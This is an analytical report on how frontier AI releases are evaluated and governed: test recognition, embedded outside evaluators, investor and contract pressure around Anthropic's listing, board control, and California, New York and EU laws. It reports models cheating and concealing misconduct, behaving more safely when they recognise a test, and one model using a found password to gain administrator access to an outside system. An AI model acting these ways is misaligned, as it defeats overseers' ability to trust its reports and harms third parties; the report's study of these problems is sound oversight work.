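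Trying harder to bring out a model's abilities may make this problem slightly worse. *Specification gaming* means meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its designer didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended weakly to do this more when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect varied substantially between models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that more reasoning time will only make a model's score more accurate.

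METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model cheated and concealed misconduct, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR warned that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Successful safety training would also reduce misbehaviour, so an evaluator needs further evidence to tell whether the training worked.

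### When a model recognises a test

Models are good at recognising tests, and newer ones are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of AI at work in tests from 333 records of AI in real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

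These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test during ordinary work, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each conversation was a test. They treat the scores as an upper limit, which holds only if the models answered honestly. The scores also depended on the mix of conversations, since every model rated those written by Claude as less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

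Researchers disagree about how often models that recognise a test still behave as they would elsewhere. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding what they had done. The models then took fewer covert actions, but more often mentioned that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that the rate of covert actions changed when Schoen's team added or removed such remarks in the models' written reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

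Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of several open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Other researchers have found effects whose direction varies between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's score for recognising tests to calculate how far to correct its safety results.

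Suppose Alder's model takes unauthorised actions in 5 percent of real tasks but in only 0.5 percent of tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, Alder will measure a rate of 1.4 percent (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5). If the next version recognises 95 percent, the safety team will see the measured rate fall by about half, to 0.7 percent, although the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

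Alder could search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but it wouldn't catch every case. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training, according to Li and colleagues. But Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that a model that has learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning that it is being tested. This makes Anthropic's leak of evaluations into its training data more worrying, because the effect might not show up in the model's reasoning.

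Evaluation awareness matters less when a model succeeds at a capability test, because a working cyberattack still works if the model knows that the target is a simulation. But it can make bad behaviour hard to interpret, because a model may act recklessly when it has noticed that nothing real is at stake.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. That was honest, but it can't hold back a release unless the developer's framework treats a missing verdict like a bad one.

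Records of real use avoid much of the problem. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, using a system that protected users' privacy. But this evidence is available only after people have started using the model, and a sample of ordinary conversations may not include a rare but catastrophic failure.

### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

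Outside evaluators have less to gain from a launch, but they can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to review and approve its post, a condition it had also accepted for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions on Sol after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

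Payment creates a similar dependence, and credit ratings provide evidence of its effect. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging the companies in 1974, after which its ratings rose to match. The increase was mostly among bonds that had higher expected fees or weaker credit.

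An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), some factories received randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid those auditors, and independent staff rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

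AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to hire evaluators and have some tests repeated. For now, developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing arrangements with nonprofits that would use their own money, though they would still need Anthropic's permission.

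An evaluator may depend more on a single AI developer than a rating agency does on a single client, because there are so few frontier developers. If it loses access to OpenAI, it has few other developers to evaluate. The developers' own checks don't make up for this dependence. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve published frameworks scored zero for the involvement of internal auditors, although some companies may do more than they have written down.

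METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence that an evaluator can publicly criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its view that the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic still gave METR much more access later that year. This case involves only one developer and one evaluator, and the public can't know which critics were never invited.

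### What embedded evaluators can do

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

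| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

At the highest level, Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's findings and can remove only narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was removed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol. But SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons, can't publish at all unless Anthropic agrees.

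Close access could help evaluators check both the developer's choices and the model's behaviour. An embedded evaluator could see how many versions of a test the company ran, how long it spent on elicitation and which results it left out of the system card. METR argues that only deep access to internal systems, not a traditional evaluation before release, can show whether training is making models behave better or just making them better at evading the company's monitoring. But access doesn't remove honest error, since a result based on ten attempts is just as uncertain when an outsider observes the test.

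So far, METR's most substantial findings about Anthropic have come from work outside the embedded programme. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess how fast the company's models were improving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

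Under that arrangement Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. The second reason concerns safety, but it also suits a company that wants to keep its lead.

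METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written and revised that threshold itself, and without METR's access, the public would have had only the company's own judgement of whether its models had crossed it.

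The embedded programme's narrower redaction rules might let METR publish more of its evidence next time, but the programme is small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. It also quotes John Strand, who owns another security company. He called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

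Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes, and a bank can't choose who examines it. METR can publish its objections to a release, but Anthropic chose METR and still decides whether to release the model.

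## Do investors reward caution or speed?

Investors mostly reward growth, and a frontier developer grows by releasing new models. Nobody has yet shown that investors also reward caution. The best-known evidence that they do is the 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced the training delay, but too much else happened around that day to attribute the rise to the delay.

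The people who finance, supply, insure or control an AI company can make it easier or harder for managers to act on safety test results, though few of them see the raw results. A higher share price lets the company raise funds more cheaply and makes its staff richer. Lenders and suppliers expect payment on fixed dates, insurers can charge more for dangerous conduct, and whoever controls the board can replace the chief executive who decides on releases.

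Anthropic's prospectus, in which it told investors about its business and risks, is the fullest account of these pressures at any frontier developer. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and it published the prospectus on 26 October. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

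### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported Anthropic's warning that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company disclosed that it had already delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It said such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

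Investors also learned that Anthropic was unlikely to slow down much on its own. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the rest of its plan to pace the frontier required the whole industry to take part. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve it. Amodei announced some unilateral steps a month later, such as the 14-day wait, but they were modest.

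Anthropic also warned about going too fast. With Claude helping to develop new models, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted by Boston 25 News. Flaws could also pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic described earlier evaluations in which four models reached real computer systems because an error had left their test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. NDTV reported that Anthropic had not previously disclosed these failures.

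Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there doesn't mean managers expect the event to happen. But the training delay and the escapes had already happened. Going public therefore led Anthropic to disclose safety information it had not volunteered.

Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards. Both could be accurate, since a delay can be good for the public and expensive for shareholders. But the emphasis did change. In thezvi's view, the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, while Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

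### Contracts that Anthropic must pay whatever happens

Anthropic gets much of its computing power under take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay a minimum sum even if it uses less. It must spend at least $111.1 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in a confidential draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon materially breaches it, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

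Some arrangements are more flexible. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic had said in the draft it could cancel most of an earlier, smaller version of that deal with 90 days' notice.

Press reports of Anthropic's total computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because Anthropic blacked out the total in its October prospectus and journalists added up different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* noted the redaction, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relayed Fortune's count. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes a later version of the prospectus, in which Anthropic gave its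 own figure.

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft | Ten years of spending with six partners, about 80 percent of it payable regardless |
| $417 billion | Fortune's count, October prospectus | Agreements with computing providers |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Fortune's count, October prospectus | Those agreements and reserved future capacity |
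| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, 26 October | Commitments and potential spending |
| $900.9 billion | Later version of the prospectus | Long-term purchase commitments and leases |

The $900.9 billion is the best guide to what Anthropic owes, though it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, which is over $100 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used another method and estimated a similar figure, an average of $103 billion a year for the five largest deals once the suppliers had delivered everything.

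At that rate, six weeks of computing power costs about $12 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so it must keep growing to pay these bills. Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If an evaluation team asks for another month of elicitation on a finished model, managers know that customers are losing interest in the older models while the company keeps paying for computing power.

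The contracts put less pressure on training decisions, because Anthropic can use the chips from a postponed training run to serve customers. It says their demand exceeds its computing power. The loss comes later, when the next model reaches the market late.

Anthropic has argued that commercial pressure can help safety. According to its account in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, a company that can't release a dangerous model without safeguards has a financial reason to finish them on time. But such a company has the same financial reason to relax the rule, and Anthropic has since removed or redefined some of its thresholds.

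For now, the company has enough money to delay a release. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay $103 billion a year for 15 months without any revenue. The listing and a private share sale then raised about $107 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Investors couldn't soon force a release by withholding money, but they would have much more influence if revenue stopped growing before the largest bills arrived.

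### Partners, lenders and staff

Amazon has no vote at Anthropic and no seat on its board, but its financing can still encourage growth. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in loans or other financing, in $5 billion installments that are each released when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. The reported terms include no payment for reaching a safety milestone. Sales through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and all three companies sell their own AI models. Anthropic warned in the draft that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests.

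Lenders have more reason than shareholders to favour caution. If Anthropic becomes ten times as valuable, a bondholder still gets only the promised interest and repayment, but if the company fails, the bondholder may lose most of the loan. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders see some chance of failure. They would care about a security breach that ruined the company. But thezvi points out that a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave the bonds and the shares equally worthless, so investors gain nothing by pricing it in.

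Owning company stock can give the people who run safety tests a financial reason to play down what they find. Suppose a safety researcher at Alder owns $3 million of its stock. If her honest report delayed a launch and cut the share price by 10 percent, she would lose $300,000. She might submit it anyway, particularly if she joined because she was worried about the danger, but an outside evaluator without shares wouldn't face that choice.

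### Why insurance provides little discipline

Insurance could make a developer pay in advance for the risks it creates. In the earlier example, Alder could spend $100 million on another month of safeguards or accept a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. A fair premium for covering the whole disaster would be $500 million. If the extra month removed the danger, Alder would save money by waiting.

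If insurers would cover only the first $10 billion of damage, however, the fair premium would fall to $10 million, and releasing the model immediately would again be cheaper. Anthropic described a similar situation to investors, warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and that the whole industry together might lack the money or expertise. Insurers may do more to discourage smaller accidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, once they have enough past cases to set a price.

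### Who controls Anthropic's board

Public shareholders can't vote Anthropic's management out, whether they think it is too cautious or too reckless. thezvi describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Ordinary matters |
| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects certain directors |
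| F | The seven founders, as one share | 50.1 percent on ordinary matters |
| E | Employees, largely according to shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters |

Four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide any ordinary question, and each founder keeps a vote even after giving up 98 percent of his or her stock. A founder with little stock left has less reason to rush out a model to raise the share price, but would also lose less if a decision ruined the company. Anthropic told investors that this structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*.

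Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people who don't profit from the company a role in governing it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust's designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that it would gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board.

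Critics doubted that the Trust could use this power against the owners' wishes. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. That protects the Trust from outside investors who want faster growth, but the Trust couldn't stop the founders from releasing a model that the staff also wanted to release. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks its members are better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

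Anthropic's charitable plans also depend on the share price. Its public benefit subsidiary received about 847 million shares, and the board may give it more each time the price rises by another 50 percent. The rise on 30 November alone made those shares worth about $12 billion more. An employee who has pledged stock to charity may therefore still want the price to rise for the charity's sake.

### Why the shares rose on 30 November

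Anthropic's shares rose $14.57 that Monday to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value.

Economists use an event study to judge whether news moved a share price. They estimate what the share would have returned that day without the news, based on how it usually moves with the market, and subtract that from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return. Suppose Alder's shares usually move by 1.5 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. If the market rises 1 percent on the day of an announcement and Alder's shares rise 6 percent, the abnormal return is 4.5 percent. To attribute it to the announcement, an economist also needs to know how much the shares vary on ordinary days, and that investors didn't already know the news and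 nothing else important happened.

Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, which gives five returns from one close to the next. Suppose those returns averaged zero, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 6 percent. If these figures came from a year of trading, any rise above about 12 percent would fall outside the range expected on 95 percent of days. With only five returns, the estimates are so uncertain that the limit rises to about 18 percent, and a gain of 15.9 percent would fall within the expected range.

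The shares had been volatile. They opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, down 13 percent. By early December they had fallen below $83 and then risen above their opening price, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100*.

A second difficulty is that MSCI, which compiles share indexes that many funds copy, added Anthropic to a major index as of the close on 30 November. Funds that copy the index had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote. Nolan reported a rise of roughly 7 percent when the market opened, so more than half of the day's gain came later. That would fit funds buying towards the close, but also investors taking a few hours to digest a long essay.

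However, index buying may not explain much of the rise. MSCI's decision was public by 20 November, so traders had time to buy shares to resell to the funds, and some of the effect should have come earlier. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7 percent on the day the company joined another index, the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

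The hardest problem is that the delay was already public. Anthropic had disclosed it in the October prospectus, so anyone who bought at $83 could have known that the next model would start training more than a month late. On 30 November, investors learned further details, including that the delay might be extended, and read Amodei's proposals for new laws. Minute-by-minute prices might help to separate the effect of the essay from that of the index buying, but they couldn't show how investors reacted when they first learned of the delay. Anthropic's shares weren't yet trading at that point, and the prospectus contained hundreds of pages of other new information.

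### Did a pause fail to destroy value?

Anthropic's November pause was not followed by the ruinous losses some people had expected, but it was much more limited than the pause in one fictional account from the spring of 2026. In that account, Anthropic stops all training indefinitely because its safety techniques no longer work, and analysts expect its value to fall by 50 to 70 percent. In November, Anthropic delayed one training run until January. It had released new versions of its main models earlier that month and said that nothing had gone wrong.

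The rise makes a large penalty for the essay unlikely. If the essay had cut the price by 10 percent, everything else that day would have had to raise it by about 29 percent. Investors might already have marked Anthropic down for the delay in October, but the final offer price is evidence against this too. Anthropic first proposed $70 to $78 a share and eventually charged $83, so demand was strong among investors who had been told about the delay. This suggests that a developer can pause for six weeks without driving shareholders away. A pause of a year, or one that kept a finished product off the market, would be a much harder test.

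### OpenAI's decision to stay private

OpenAI decided in September not to list its shares in 2026. StartupCafe, citing CNBC, reported that Altman said an offering would be inappropriate in the current circumstances, amid growing concern about the safety of advanced AI. He said this on the day Amodei published his first essay on slowing down.

If public shareholders push a company towards faster releases, staying private could make it easier for OpenAI to hold models back. But OpenAI did not delay its listing by much. A month earlier, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees that it might list in 2027, or sooner if the business grew strongly. Yeni Şafak also reported a commercial motive: OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. OpenAI may have had both reasons.

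As a private company, OpenAI still faces pressure from investors because it needs their money, but it doesn't have to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's, in which it would have to describe its safety failures under threat of legal action. A listing can therefore increase the pressure on a developer while giving outsiders more information about how the developer responds to it.

### Caution or proof of capability?

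Investors who bought on 30 November might have valued the caution itself. The security work protects Anthropic's most valuable property, its model weights, which a thief could use without paying for the training. Better alignment could prevent lawsuits and reassure business customers. Shareholders have good reason to want these precautions, but much less reason to want those that mainly benefit outsiders, such as a strict biological filter that also turns away paying researchers.

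They might instead have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be exceptionally powerful, since a company doesn't usually redesign its security for an ordinary product. That weekend, Nolan reported unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumours as probably exaggerated, but a buyer who believed them would have had a reason unrelated to caution to pay more for the shares. Other buyers may have hoped that the laws Amodei proposed would slow Anthropic's rivals.

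We can't separate these motives using one day's price. Investors' reaction to growth is a little clearer. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, as its quarterly growth slowed from 145 to 45 percent. Yeni Şafak linked the fall to slower growth and competition from cheaper models. Safety incidents and training pauses in the same months could also have contributed, so this evidence is also inconclusive, but it is consistent with Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company reports that nearly all its sales depend on new models.

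Bond prices could help distinguish the two readings. Bondholders gain when Anthropic becomes less likely to fail but get little from an impressive new model. A rise in the bonds on 30 November would therefore favour the caution reading, while a rise in the shares alone would favour the capability reading. If Amodei extends the delay in January, that will be new information, and the shares will by then have about 30 days of trading history.

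## Do laws and government testing correct the process?

Laws now correct a small part of the process. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, the European Union imposes similar duties, and New York's begin in January 2027. But developers still set most of the thresholds and run most of the tests, so a company can usually lower its standards legally if it does so openly. In the most forceful government intervention of 2026, the American government used export controls, not these laws, to restrict two Anthropic models in June. It did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic took both models offline for more than two weeks.

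### How company policies became law

In the findings of Senate Bill 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public. The law made these frameworks mandatory for any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

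Such a company must explain in a framework how it deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework has to describe the company's thresholds, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum for any of them.

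New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Caitlin Andrews, reporting for a privacy professionals' association, wrote that the amendments followed pressure from the technology industry. The original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendments cut both limits by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

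Much of the new text of New York's law came from California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also repeats California's sentence about developers "taking due care". A practice that began as one company's policy became law in two states within about three years.

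The European Union's AI Act went further in one respect, requiring makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic signed, so it must assess cyberattacks under the Code even though version 3.0 of its own policy no longer mentioned them. Meta refused to sign and must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

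| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer, for the four dangers in the Code | The developer | The developer |
| Who tests | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators; the European Commission may also test | The developer | The developer |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The framework, and a report on each new model | The framework, and a report on each new model |
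| When the developer must explain a change | Within five business days, to the Commission's AI Office | Within 30 days, publicly | Within 30 days, publicly |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

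At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The highest European fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which would cost more than any American fine.

New York's law may become stricter than California's without another vote. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law alongside the Attorney General and can write further rules. Pozza and colleagues point out that developers in New York must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

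### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic considered theft serious enough to postpone training a model, yet under this definition it might not have to tell the state if someone stole a model's weights.

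OpenAI may not have had to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under the only American incident-reporting law then in force for frontier developers, even though the attack led it to pause training and rewrite its safety framework. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count.

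The public will learn little about individual incidents. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's annual reports start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### Do developers promise less when promises bind them?

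A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose Alder is deciding whether to promise eight weeks of safety testing for every model. The promise would be worth $5 million in easier hiring and customers' trust. Alder thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will break the promise for an urgent launch, which would cost it $10 million in reputation. Without a fine, the promise has an expected value of $3 million (5 − 0.2 × 10), so it is worth making.

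A fine of $1 million lowers that value only to $2.8 million, so Alder still makes the promise. A $30 million fine would lower it to −$3 million, and Alder would instead promise five weeks or say nothing specific. Even the larger fine might not protect the public. If launching early were worth $50 million, Alder would still break an eight-week promise, because the fine and the lost reputation would total $40 million.

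A legal minimum of eight weeks would stop Alder from promising less, though the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make the company wait. Current American fines alone are probably too small to discourage companies from making promises, but companies also have to consider lawyers' fees, investigations and the embarrassment of a public case.

Anthropic's separate, weaker framework for California offers some support for this argument. It lets the company keep making stronger promises in its own policy, with less legal risk if it breaks them. If the argument is right, a company will want flexibility when its promises become enforceable, and Amodei cited flexibility in defending the framework.

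The wider evidence is weaker. In the revisions Zhu compared, 61 percent of material changes before January 2026 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 39 percent afterwards. Meta's single revision accounts for more than half of that fall. California's law also requires developers to justify changes, but they failed to explain 60 percent of changes clearly before it took effect and 67 percent afterwards. Because the comparison covers only eight revisions by different companies, it can't separate the law's influence from everything else that changed.

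California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and does five can't claim it did eight. But if it promises only "appropriate testing", a prosecutor would have difficulty proving that its claim to have complied was false.

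### Duties that begin at release

California requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, and defines deployment as making the model available to anyone outside the company except an evaluator. A developer can therefore use a very capable model for its own research for months before it has to publish a report.

Suppose Alder finishes training a model in January, uses it to develop its next model, and releases it in September. The public gets the report eight months after the risk of theft or misbehaviour began. If Alder abandons the model in August, the public gets no report.

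California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. European officials may hear about a model even earlier, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will meet the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

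Tying a report to a launch can also make the testing worse. The weeks before a launch are already busy, and everyone at Alder wants to meet the date. If the safety team falls behind, managers can delay the product or shorten the elicitation work, and outsiders will notice only the delay. A report due every quarter would give the team less reason to rush for any one launch.

A weakness of quarterly reports is that a model may be in use for weeks before the next report is due, so regulators would have to judge its safety from the previous model's results. That works if models improve slowly enough between reports and the safeguards are strong enough for a model somewhat better than the last one tested. The interval between reports has to shorten as AI speeds up its own development.

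Checking models before internal use would avoid the delay, but it would put the same time pressure on an earlier stage and make companies more reluctant to accept the law. Strict checks only at public release could also encourage a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where the model can still accelerate research and few outsiders can examine it.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

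A law can also reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the model, a weak rule that applies only to the specialist can lead the developer to do less work on safety.

In this example, Alder is the developer and Rowan, another invented company, is a specialist that sells to hospitals. Safety starts at zero. Alder adds to it first, then Rowan can add more. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Adding an amount *x* costs *x*², so each further improvement costs more than the last.

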